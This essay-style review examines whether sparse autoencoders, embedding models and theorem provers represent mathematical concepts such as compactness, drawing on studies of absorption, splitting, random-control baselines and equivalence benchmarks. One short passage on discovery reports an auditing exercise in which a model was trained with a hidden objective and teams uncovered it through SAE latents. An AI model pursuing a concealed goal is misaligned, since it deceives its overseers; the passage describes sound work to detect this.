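There is better evidence that SAEs reflect mathematics as a field. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They grouped latents that tended to be active in the same blocks, without using the latents' directions. One group was active mainly on mathematics and code.

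The researchers next tested whether latents in the same group also point in similar directions. They trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction alone, then repeated the test with random directions. The real directions gave better predictions than the random ones by 74 standard deviations, so the clustering is not due to chance.

However, the groups are very coarse. A latent for homology would presumably belong to the same group as one for Python syntax, so we learn little about either from their shared group. Brackets, symbols and short variable names may be part of what the group has in common. The result shows that a dictionary can have a mathematical region, but not whether that region contains a feature as specific as one for compactness.

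### How large a dictionary would homology need?

The Anthropic researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge latent in 2024 also reported that rarer concepts systematically require larger dictionaries to have a latent. They trained SAEs of three sizes, which *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives as 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The relationship makes sense because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and a latent for a common concept improves the reconstruction of more activations than a latent for a rare one.

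As a rough rule, suppose that a dictionary of N latents includes a concept only if the concept occurs at least once in N tokens. If "homology", in its topological sense, occurs once in 2 million tokens of general text, a dictionary would need about 2 million latents to include it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five public collections of SAEs, and the widest dictionaries it lists have about 256,000 latents. Its figures for other groups' collections are second-hand and may omit larger versions. By this rule, a dictionary of 256,000 latents would be about eight times too small, while the two larger Anthropic dictionaries would be large enough.

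The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an occurrence. If the concept is active on 40 tokens around each mention of the word, it occurs once in 50,000 tokens, and a dictionary of 65,000 latents might include it. The training text also matters. In papers on topology, "homology" might occur once in a few thousand tokens, so a modestly sized SAE trained on mathematical text could have a latent for it. An SAE trained on general text may instead have a latent for the biological sense of the word.

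An experiment by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provides a check on the rule, although it used artificial activations instead of a language model's. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. The most common direction occurred about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for every direction to have its own.

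The best SAE design recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If each design recovered exactly the most common ones, the best design missed everything rarer than about 1 in 1,100, and the others missed everything rarer than about 1 in 30 or 40. The rule predicts a cut-off of 1 in 3,200, so it seems to overestimate how well SAEs recover rare directions. The public dictionaries may therefore be further from capturing homology than the calculation suggests.

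If a search of a public SAE finds no latent for a research-level concept, that is very weak evidence that the model has no direction for it, because we would expect the search to fail whether or not the direction exists.

### Splitting

Making the dictionary larger creates a different problem, called splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for homology, while a larger one might replace it with separate latents for persistent homology (used in data analysis), the homology of groups, and the homology of knots. The number of latents for a concept therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, though splitting isn't always a mistake, since these are real subdivisions of the subject. Each of the new latents would also fail the test of generality.

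Results for a much simpler concept suggest that a single concept can be spread across thousands of SAE latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to search for the smallest set of latents that controls which country Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city. In three SAEs of different designs, each with about 65,000 latents, the method selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654. Some of this spread is expected because different countries may need different latents, but there are only about 200 countries. Hoang and colleagues also found that removing a single latent rarely has one consistent effect across contexts.

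A dictionary large enough to include a feature for a rare concept, such as homology, may split more common concepts, such as continuity, into dozens of features, so no single dictionary size is likely to suit all of mathematics.

### Absorption

In absorption, a latent for a special case also represents the general concept, and the general latent does not activate on that case. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Let g and s be orthogonal unit vectors, with g representing compactness and s representing closed intervals such as [0, 1]. A passage about a closed interval gives the activation g + s, and a passage about some other compact space gives g.

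| | Latents for g and s | Latents for g and (g + s)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for another compact space | α | α |
| Penalty for a closed interval | 2α | 1.41α |
| Is the latent for g active on closed intervals? | Yes | No |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one on the right has a lower penalty, so training favours it. This works because every closed interval is compact, so s never occurs without g and the SAE never has to reconstruct s alone. Training similarly favours the dictionary on the right in SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their values, since one active latent replaces two.

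Mathematical concepts should be especially prone to absorption because they form strict hierarchies. Every closed interval is compact, every compact metric space is complete, and every cyclic group is commutative. A researcher could find a latent that activates on spheres and the Cantor set, label it "compactness" and never notice that it doesn't activate on [0, 1], the first example students learn. If she then ablated the latent, the model would still reason correctly about closed intervals, and she might conclude that the model doesn't use compactness as a feature.

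No one appears to have measured absorption for advanced mathematics. A possible sign of absorption comes from Qwen3-1.7B, where He and colleagues replaced the outputs of the attention layers with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance survived. With the same number of active latents, a dictionary of 65,000 latents gave less stable results than one of 16,000. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes, but their experiment did not isolate either.

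### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random initializations. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity among the known problems with SAEs. In mathematics, it may be hard to say which set of latents is right. One SAE might have a latent for spaces in which every open cover has a finite subcover and another for Hausdorff spaces. A second SAE might have one latent for spaces with both properties and another for spaces with only the finite-subcover property. Mathematicians divide these spaces in both ways. Many French authors and algebraic geometers reserve "compact" for spaces with both properties and call those with only the finite-subcover property "quasi-compact".

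An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong. In a version of the experiment with artificial activations where all 3,200 directions were equally common, one popular design accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet only 3 of the true directions had a close match in its dictionary. The design that had done best with unequal frequencies recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The experiment did not compare repeated training runs, but it makes their disagreement less surprising, because good reconstruction does not guarantee that two runs will learn the same features.

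A latent for homology that appeared in one training run might therefore reflect that run more than the model. A sensible precaution would be to retrain the SAE several times and check whether the latent reappears. Even if it reappeared every time, it could reflect a bias that all the runs share, such as the bias toward common concepts.

### Curves covered by tiles

Some concepts vary continuously, or at least have a natural order. Language models often arrange the values of such a concept along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Ideally, a few latents would span the space that contains the curve, and their activations would vary smoothly along it. Alternatively, each latent can cover one stretch of the curve.

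Tiling can lower an SAE's penalty, much as absorption does. Suppose the SAE must reconstruct a point on a circle of radius 1, at 45 degrees. Latents along the two axes need values of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41α. A latent that points at 45 degrees needs a value of 1, for a penalty of α. With enough spare latents, the SAE can lower its penalty around the whole circle by covering it with tiles.

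Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. The SAEs fell between the two extremes. Rebuilding a curve well took many more latents than the curve has dimensions, and the latents overlapped. In the case of years, most SAEs had some latents that were active on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone inspecting one of these latents would be unlikely to guess that it was part of a representation of time.

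A mathematical counterpart might be the dimension of a space. If a model places curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional spaces along a line or curve, an SAE might have one latent for surfaces and another for three-dimensional spaces but none for dimension. The researcher would have to find the whole group of latents to see the concept. Bhalla and colleagues recovered such groups for temperature and colour by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude one another. Comparing the latents' directions did not work. This is a reason for caution about the clusters that Li and colleagues found, because researchers may be able to tell from a latent's direction that it is mathematical but not which concept it helps to represent.

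They also suggest that tiling explains why dictionaries differ between runs, since there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. This may be true of years and colours, but whether it applies to compactness is less clear, because a space is either compact or not, and nobody has shown that models arrange such concepts along curves.

### Do latents track reasoning or its vocabulary?

The most thorough test of whether latents represent something as abstract as a proof technique concerns reasoning in general. In 2025, Andrey Galichin and colleagues claimed to have found reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Galichin's team chose a vocabulary associated with reasoning and looked for latents that are active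 mainly on those words. A latent that only detects the word "wait" would score very well by this method, even though it doesn't represent reasoning.

Ma and colleagues tested Galichin's SAE and several others, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data. They compared ordinary web text with reasoning text, including a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions. For each latent, they divided the difference in average activity between the two kinds of text by the spread within each kind. They then ran two tests on the 100 latents with the largest scaled differences in each combination.

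In the first test, they took the words on which each supposed reasoning latent was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became significantly more active. Those figures include small effects and count each latent by its strongest response among several kinds of insertion, which makes a positive result more likely. If we count only large effects, the share is still large, ranging from 23 to 66 per cent across the main models.

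Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 of the remaining latents from each combination, 248 in all, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. In up to ten rounds per latent, Gemini proposed what the latent detected and wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the latent would barely activate even though the argument was the same. On this evidence, none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and 236 were judged with high confidence to track something else. Typical examples responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

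Zero out of 248 is a striking result, but the test is very strict. An adversary with ten attempts might also find counterexamples to latents that most researchers accept, so it would help to run the same test on the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The result also doesn't directly refute Galichin and colleagues, because Ma and colleagues used their own method to select latents from Galichin's SAE and didn't test the ones Galichin had identified. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model might represent reasoning across many latents at once, or in a form that no single latent could show.

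They also suggest why SAEs might capture vocabulary more readily, and the explanation applies to mathematical concepts at least as well. Suppose an activation combines a fixed cue, such as the word "compact", with an equally strong part that varies from proof to proof and is spread at random over many perpendicular directions. If both strengths are 1 and the sparsity penalty is α = 0.2, the best code reduces every component by 0.1 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. If the variable part is spread over 100 directions, each of its components has a typical size of 0.1, and their theorem implies that at most 48 per cent of the variable part's squared length survives. With 900 directions, the limit is 0.3 per cent.

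If the role of compactness in proofs is spread out like this, even an SAE with a perfect dictionary could capture the word but not its role. The theorem can't settle whether the role is spread out, which is the point in dispute. It does show that we would probably find a latent for the vocabulary of compactness whether or not the model also represents its role.

The same tests would be easy to adapt to a concept such as compactness. A researcher could insert the words "compact", "cover" and "finite" into a passage of algebra, and separately rewrite a compactness argument in terms of convergent subsequences. A latent for compactness should activate on the rewritten argument but not on the algebra passage.

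### Random directions as a control

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with baseline SAEs that had some weights fixed at random values. If the standard quality measures reflect real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much better.

They used three kinds of restricted SAE. A frozen decoder gives each latent a fixed random direction, though the SAE can still learn when to activate it. A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to, but its threshold can still change. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The table gives results for SAEs of two common designs, at slightly different levels of sparsity.

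| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of the best single latent as a probe | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success in editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The label score, which measures how well a language model can predict from a latent's description which passages activate it, matters most for the Lie algebra latent. The soft-frozen SAEs scored almost as high as the ordinary ones, and had latents for things like measurements and future deadlines. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that training found one of the model's own features.

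However, the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a real feature, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a good deal about the model. The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner control, and they were clearly worse at reconstructing activations and editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

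Their result for single latents as probes is the hardest to dismiss. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any set of labels by luck. Suppose a researcher has 20 short passages, half of them about compact spaces, and each of 73,728 latents has a one-half probability of being active on each passage, whatever its content. About 15 of the latents will still classify at least 18 of the passages correctly. Real latents are active much less often, but the same problem arises. It is worst for research-level concepts because labelled examples are scarce. As with any probe, the researcher should test the chosen latent on fresh passages, and she should repeat the procedure with a random dictionary of the same size.

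None of these tests involved mathematical concepts. The closest counterpart from research mathematics is the test on Schubert structure constants, in which the best SAE latent did no better than the best of the same number of random directions. However, that SAE was for a small network trained on a single task.

### Discovery instead of detection

An SAE may be the wrong tool for detecting a concept the researcher has already chosen. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as detectors in four difficult settings: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. At least the first two are normal for a concept like homology. Korznikov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly.

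Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are more useful for discovering new concepts than for detecting known ones. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) advocates using them for discovery. An SAE can suggest a concept that nobody has thought to label, and mistakes do less harm in discovery. If a latent suggests a connection between two theorems, a mathematician can check the connection herself, even if the latent is inactive on some relevant passages or wouldn't appear in another training run.

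There are some successes of this kind outside mathematics. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to identify it. One team did so quickly by finding latents that were active on prompts meant to elicit worrying behaviour, then reading the training examples that activated the same latents. While searching for groups, Bhalla and colleagues also found a representation they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

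In mathematics, it would be interesting to find a latent that is active on passages that share an idea but no vocabulary. For example, a latent might respond both to finite subcovers and to the compactness theorem in logic, which states that a set of axioms has a model if every finite subset of it does. Mathematicians already know that connection, so a latent that linked two arguments in an unfamiliar way would be more valuable, whether or not it was the model's "real" feature for anything.

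The defence is a good one, but it helps least with the task that most needs it, understanding a machine-generated proof of a famous conjecture. The important ideas may occur in that proof and nowhere else, and SAEs trained on general text are least likely to have latents for such ideas. Training an SAE on many of the model's own proofs would make the ideas less rare in the training data, provided that the model uses them more than once.

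### Ideas that belong to no token

Even a perfect dictionary would describe the activation at only one token, and most methods for judging latents rely on these single-token values. Ma and colleagues, for instance, split their texts into 64-token pieces and scored each latent by its highest value in a piece. This measure suits a latent for a phrase, but it would miss a pattern that is weak at every token and appears only over the length of a proof.

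A pair of proofs could help test whether an SAE latent tracks the use of compactness or only its vocabulary. In the first proof, every point of a compact space has its own radius, so finitely many of the corresponding balls cover the space. In the second, there are only finitely many points. Both proofs then continue with the same line, "let r be the smallest of the radii r₁, ..., rₙ", but only in the first is the list finite because of compactness. If a latent is active on that line in the first proof and inactive in the second, and this pattern holds in other pairs with different wording, it tracks more than vocabulary. If no latent distinguishes the proofs, the SAE may have missed the relevant direction, or the model may not represent the reason for the finite list at that line. The model can choose the smallest radius correctly either way, because the list is already finite in the text.

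## Do models represent equivalent statements alike?

For a structuralist, "every open cover has a finite subcover" and "every sequence has a convergent subsequence" describe the same property of a metric space, compactness, and neither is the better definition of it. If a model has the concept and not just the wordings, it should treat the two alike. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction by measuring how close together text-search models place equivalent statements, how well chatbots and theorem provers perform when a result is restated in another form, and whether a model's activations for one form can replace its activations for another. Only the third test gives direct evidence about features.

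### Five kinds of equivalence

A model need not represent all equivalent statements alike. The statements below are all equivalent to "every open cover of the metric space X has a finite subcover".

| Kind of equivalence | Equivalent statement |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | From any open cover of X one can choose finitely many sets that still cover X. |
| Change of notation | If X is the union of open sets Uᵢ, then X = Uᵢ₁ ∪ ... ∪ Uᵢₙ for some i₁, ..., iₙ. |
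| Translation into Lean | CompactSpace X |
| Equivalent definition | Every sequence in X has a subsequence that converges in X. |
| Equivalence by a theorem | Every continuous real-valued function on X is bounded. |

Paraphrasing a statement or changing its notation affects only its style, so a representation of compactness should survive both. It should also survive translation into Lean, although the translation can hide a change of definition. For example, Mathlib defines compactness in terms of filters, which are closely related to nets, and proves the open-cover version as a theorem. The last two rows both need a proof, and mathematicians call one a definition and the other a result partly by custom.

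We shouldn't require a model to represent all provably equivalent statements alike. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. A model that gave all provable equivalents the same activation would therefore give the same one to Tychonoff's theorem and to "7 is prime". Even an interesting equivalence can link very different statements. Tychonoff's theorem is provably equivalent to the axiom of choice using only the other usual axioms of set theory, but the theorem is about products of spaces and the axiom is about picking a member from each of many sets.

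This problem also comes up in practice. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote competition problems in Lean and obtained a machine-checked certificate of equivalence for every rewrite. They still reviewed the rewrites by hand to remove those that changed the mathematical content.

A reasonable standard therefore requires only partial overlap. The activations for two definitions of compactness should share a component for compactness only where the definitions are equivalent, and may otherwise differ. A model that represented the sequential and open-cover definitions identically would make mistakes about the space of countable ordinals, which satisfies the first but not the second.

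### Embeddings of equivalent statements

An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that a search engine can look for texts with nearby vectors. Ye and colleagues tested whether such models give equivalent statements nearby vectors. Their dataset, MELD, has 270 pairs of statements, 30 for each of nine pairs of fields, such as vector spaces and modules, measure theory and probability, or algebraic topology and group theory. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs from a description of how the two fields are connected. The researchers edited the pairs to make their wording less alike, and GPT-5.5 then checked that both statements were valid and equivalent. The statements cover basic graduate material, which is closer to research mathematics than most of the evidence in interpretability.

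One pair concerns the identity map on A. In set theory, it is the function that sends every element of A to itself. In category theory, it is the arrow from A to A that leaves other arrows unchanged when composed with them.

Ye and colleagues embedded all 540 statements and, for each one, ranked the other 539 from nearest to farthest. The last two models in the table are their own, and the bottom row shows what a random ranking would give.

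| Model | Partner is nearest (%) | Partner in nearest 5 (%) | Partner in nearest 20 (%) | Mean rank of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0 | 62.8 | 88.9 | 10.3 |
| harrier-oss-v1-27b | 19.4 | 48.3 | 78.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0 | 47.8 | 78.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 13.7 | 45.0 | 70.2 | 21.4 |
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 10.4 | 35.2 | 64.6 | 25.6 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8 | 11.1 | 31.7 | 94.7 |
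| MathLeap-Octen-8B | 28.9 | 63.7 | 89.8 | 9.3 |
| MathLeap-Qwen-8B | 27.2 | 63.1 | 89.8 | 9.7 |
| Random order | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 270 |

The best existing model ranked the equivalent statement first only a quarter of the time. When the researchers plotted the statements about vector spaces and modules in two dimensions, they formed one cluster for each subject, with each statement and its equivalent in opposite clusters. The researchers conclude that embedding models group statements by terminology instead of by the underlying mathematics.

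The table supports the milder conclusion that Octen's embeddings contain a good deal of information linking the two versions of a result, though less than they contain about the field. If field alone determined the ranking, the 29 other statements in the same field would come first and no partner could rank higher than 30th, but Octen placed 89 per cent of partners in the top 20. Some of that information may just be vocabulary the two versions still share, since Ye and colleagues report no comparison with a method that only counts shared words.

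Some of the separation is also correct, because not all the paired statements are fully equivalent. Wang and colleagues, who used MELD to study restatements, point out that in three of its nine field pairs one field strictly generalises the other. The identity arrow of category theory also covers groups and topological spaces, so the two statements about identity maps are not equivalent in the way the definitions of compactness are. In another pair, algebraic topology and group theory, translation loses information.

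One defence of the models is that embeddings are trained for search, and somebody searching for a result about modules usually wants other texts about modules. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) plots a sample of 10,000 embedded theorems, finds algebraic geometry well away from probability and probability overlapping with statistics, and takes this as evidence that the embeddings are meaningful. It also rewrites theorems as plain-language slogans before embedding them, because embedding models struggle with heavy notation.

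There is a more basic reason why MELD can't rule out a shared feature. Nearness depends on the whole vector, whereas a feature may be one direction in it. Imagine vectors with four entries, for the vocabulary of vector spaces, the vocabulary of modules, the content of a theorem P and the content of a theorem Q:

- P in terms of vector spaces: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- P in terms of modules: (0, 3, 1, 0)
- Q in terms of vector spaces: (3, 0, 0, 1)

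The cosine of the angle between two vectors, a common measure of nearness, is 0.9 for the two statements about vector spaces and 0.1 for the two versions of P. These statements therefore cluster by vocabulary, as MELD's do. Yet the third entry is a perfect feature for P, and a linear probe could read it in either field. To find out whether real embeddings have such a feature, one would have to train a probe on one field's wording and test it on the other's.

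### Training an embedding to ignore wording

Ye and colleagues also tried to train embedding models to represent equivalent statements alike. They took 118,334 entries from Mathlib, each with an English description and two forms of the Lean statement. Most entries also had a description rephrased by a smaller language model. They then produced the two MathLeap models through contrastive training, which rewarded placing versions of the same entry close together and different entries far apart.

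Training raised the share of MELD partners ranked first from 17.0 to 27.2 per cent for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, even though the training data paired English with Lean, or with a light rephrasing, and not one field's language with another's. Training took about eight hours on a single processor, which suggests that it mostly made existing information more prominent instead of teaching the model new algebra. Octen, which started higher, gained only 3.9 percentage points in first place and 0.9 in the top five, and its share in the top ten fell slightly.

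The training also made both models worse at finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians ask each other research questions, and at finding the Lean results needed for a proof. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models had become too specialised. They had also generated statements that looked like the originals but meant something different, to teach the models to tell the two apart. Including these statements made performance worse, so they left them out. MELD tests only whether models represent equivalent statements alike, but a representation of mathematical content should also distinguish statements that look similar and differ in meaning.

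Embeddings seem to match statements between English and Lean more easily than between mathematical fields. In another test, Octen had to match English descriptions to Lean statements, using 3,729 pairs from 68 formalization projects. It ranked the right statement first 64 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent on MELD, which had far fewer candidates. Although Lean's syntax is very different from English prose, its names for concepts are often English words, so this result also fits the view that embeddings depend heavily on terminology.

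### Recognising a theorem in disguise

Embedding models don't write proofs, so we may learn little from their failures about the models that do. In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked generative models to name a theorem after seeing its central condition in an unfamiliar but equivalent form. For example, the triangle inequality |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y| could become "the minimum of (|x| + |y| − |x + y| − s)² over all s ≥ 0 is zero". The square can reach zero exactly when |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|.

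The researchers collected 737 named theorems from Wikipedia and had GPT-5 Pro write 29,480 transformed versions, about 40 per theorem. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each version for equivalence. Where possible, the program Z3 also checked the logical pattern behind the transformation. The researchers inspected 100 versions themselves and found no errors. To avoid testing models on theorems they had never learned, they drew 160 theorems from those that all six models labeled as known, and used six versions of each.

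GPT-5.4 Pro named the right theorem for 60.7 per cent of the 960 versions. Four other models scored between 47 and 53 per cent, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 11 per cent, mostly because it named no theorem for 831 versions. Versions that expressed a condition as an optimization problem were the hardest of the common types, with an average score of 38 per cent.

These scores do not measure how much disguising the theorems hurt performance, because the models never had to name the theorems from their standard conditions. The earlier check gave them the names and asked whether they knew the theorems, and nobody scored the answers. Many of the theorems are inequalities that are hard to identify without their names and surrounding text, so models might miss some even in textbook form. Gemma 3 12B did about as well as the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro and better than the larger Gemma 3 27B, which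 suggests that the test partly measures how readily a model guesses.

Some of the missing knowledge was recoverable. When Mazdarani and Toxtli let Qwen3 Coder 480B try again after a failure, its score rose from 47 to 75 per cent, and it named no theorems for the 960 invalid statements used as a control. A quarter of its original answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting. Hints about the field of mathematics also helped, but they led Gemma 3 27B to name a theorem for 329 of the 960 invalid statements.

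Mazdarani and Toxtli acknowledge that their test covers only theorems with a usable formula, that no proof assistant has certified the transformed versions, and that the test does not reveal what the models represent internally. The test does show that a model can know a theorem by name and still fail to recognise it from an equivalent condition.

### Moving a result to a neighbouring field

A model can also treat statements as equivalent when they are not. Wang and colleagues found that models often drop a condition when they move a result to a more general field. The models made the opposite error when they moved a result to the more specific field, where 28.3 per cent of the rewrites covered fewer objects than the original and only 0.3 per cent covered more.

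All seven models showed this pattern. On statements from MELD, the share of rewrites that became too general ranged from 47 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 73 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The three models tested on 25 results that mathematicians had written for ProofWiki made them too general 93 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that the models have learned to translate terms between neighbouring fields, but not that a translation must keep the hypotheses. They think the models do not work out the level of generality at all.

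Their own data partly contradict this. For Claude Opus 5, they sorted 45 results by what happens if the rewrite drops the condition:

| Effect of dropping the condition | Rewrites that kept the original scope |
|---|---|
| The statement becomes false | 6 of 12 |
| The statement is ill-formed | 1 of 4 |
| The statement is true of other objects | 1 of 8 |
| No consequence | 0 of 21 |

The model was much more likely to preserve the scope when the truth of the statement depended on it. A mathematician might also drop an unnecessary hypothesis, and would consider the resulting theorem better. Six rewrites failed by dropping a necessary condition, but the pattern suggests that the model distinguishes, to some extent, between necessary and unnecessary conditions. There were few cases, and two annotators disagreed about a third of them, although the ordering was the same with either annotator's labels.

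When explicitly told to state every necessary hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 stated the condition in 33 of 37 generalising rewrites, up from 8, but it also stated it more often in the other direction, where it is redundant. Wang and colleagues tested no models specialised in mathematics, and their evidence comes from only six pairs of fields. Their automatic check also misses some conditions that the rewrites do state, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

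### Proving the same theorem in two forms

A theorem prover gives a more objective test, because Lean checks its answers. Olejniczak and colleagues made between 5 and 15 equivalent versions of each of 488 competition problems, about 5,700 statements in all. The rewrites reorder terms, change notation or apply simple algebra. Three open provers then tried to prove the statements. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 78.4 per cent of the original problems in one half of the set, but 71.1 per cent when given a randomly chosen rewrite of each. In the other half, its score fell only from 61.7 to 59.7 per cent. The scores of the two other provers, both versions of Goedel-Prover, fell by three to six percentage points.

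These averages are fairly small, but some individual statements show large differences. In some cases, DeepSeek-Prover failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. Spreading attempts over several versions can help. On the second half of the set, with 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 66.8 per cent of the problems using only the original wording and 68.8 per cent when the attempts were divided among eight rewrites.

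Attempts at the same wording also vary by chance, so trying again should solve some more problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, separated this effect from that of rewording for GPT-4o-mini on problems in mathematics, logic and programming. With the original wording, the model solved 43.7 per cent of problems in one attempt and 54.8 per cent in at least one of six attempts. With the original and five free paraphrases, it solved 60.3 per cent, 5.5 percentage points more than with repetition alone. With rewrites that exposed the problem's structure, for example by listing subgoals, it solved 76.0 per cent, but those rewrites may include part of the solution, so the paraphrases are a better test of wording.

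Unequal success on equivalent problems is weak evidence that a prover represents them differently. A prover may represent two problems alike but fail at one because its proof needs an extra step to undo the rewrite. The original wording also has an advantage, according to Olejniczak and colleagues, who attribute the larger drop in one half of their problems to the provers' dependence on forms that developers had used to select models. The provers were small and did not reason at length before answering, and the problems were far from research level.

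Equal success on two equivalent wordings of a problem would also be ambiguous, because a model may connect them by reasoning. A student who learned compactness through open covers can solve a problem about convergent subsequences by first proving that the two definitions agree in metric spaces. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning could do the same, and so succeed on both wordings even if no single direction in its activations represented both definitions.

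### Exchanging activations between formats

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run and records how the output changes. If a model represents two wordings alike, it should be able to continue when an activation from one replaces the activation from the other. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) applied this idea to five language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 18 elementary concepts, such as greatest common divisors, modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q") and the intersection of sets. They expressed each concept in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps, with three examples in each form.

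Yuan and Su replaced the activation at the last token of one form with the activation from another form of the same concept, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Moving an activation from English into mathematical notation preserved 65 to 73 per cent of these tokens, averaged over layers, while moving one from English into Python preserved only 16 to 22 per cent. They suggest that the difference arises because prose and formulas describe a piece of reasoning, while code specifies how to carry it out.

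To look for a shared representation, they averaged the activations for each concept over all forms and examples and found the ten directions along which the averages differed most. When they replaced only the components along these directions, 90 to 96 per cent of the most likely tokens stayed the same, compared with 44 to 56 per cent when they replaced the whole activation. They conclude that these directions carry reasoning in a form that does not depend on notation and are enough to move it between formats.

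The experiment doesn't establish this, because a patch that does nothing would score 100 per cent, and ten random directions scored about 99. A high score could mean that the formats share a representation of the concept, or that the model makes little use of the patched directions at that token. Patching in an activation from a different concept would help distinguish these explanations. If the directions carry the concept, replacing greatest common divisors with set intersection should change the output a lot, but Yuan and Su report no such test. Removing the ten tested directions did affect the output, which counts against the explanation that the model makes little use of them, but removing five directions associated with format had a larger effect in every model. All five headline scores also lie, without explanation, above the 95 per cent confidence intervals printed beside them.

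Their probes give more direct evidence. A classifier trained to identify the 18 concepts in one form was right 33 to 60 per cent of the time in another, depending on the model, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. But the researchers generated all six forms from the same specification, so the same numbers can appear in the English, the formula and the code. The Python version of modus ponens defines a function called "modus_ponens". A probe could use such cues without detecting the reasoning, much as a probe for compactness could rely on the word "compact".

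Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied a narrower subject, arithmetic, with a more informative patch. They gave three Llama models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they found the neurons in later layers that most affected the answer, then kept those common to all three. The overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined as they included less important ones.

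They then looked for arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97 per cent of those in addition and subtraction. A patch that did nothing would correct no errors, so this is much stronger evidence than a high rate of preserved output. It shows that the later layers use the shared neurons in the same way whatever the format.

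In all three formats, those neurons may represent the answer more than the operation. The researchers patched them at the final token, in layers from which a linear probe could already decode the answer. The patch could therefore have copied "42" from one run to the other without transferring anything about how to add. A stored answer that works in every format is a general representation of a number, but the model could still process the three formats quite differently before reaching it.

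Numbers and one-step inferences are much simpler than homology. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares activations for numbers presented as text and as images, but only for whole numbers from 0 to 99.

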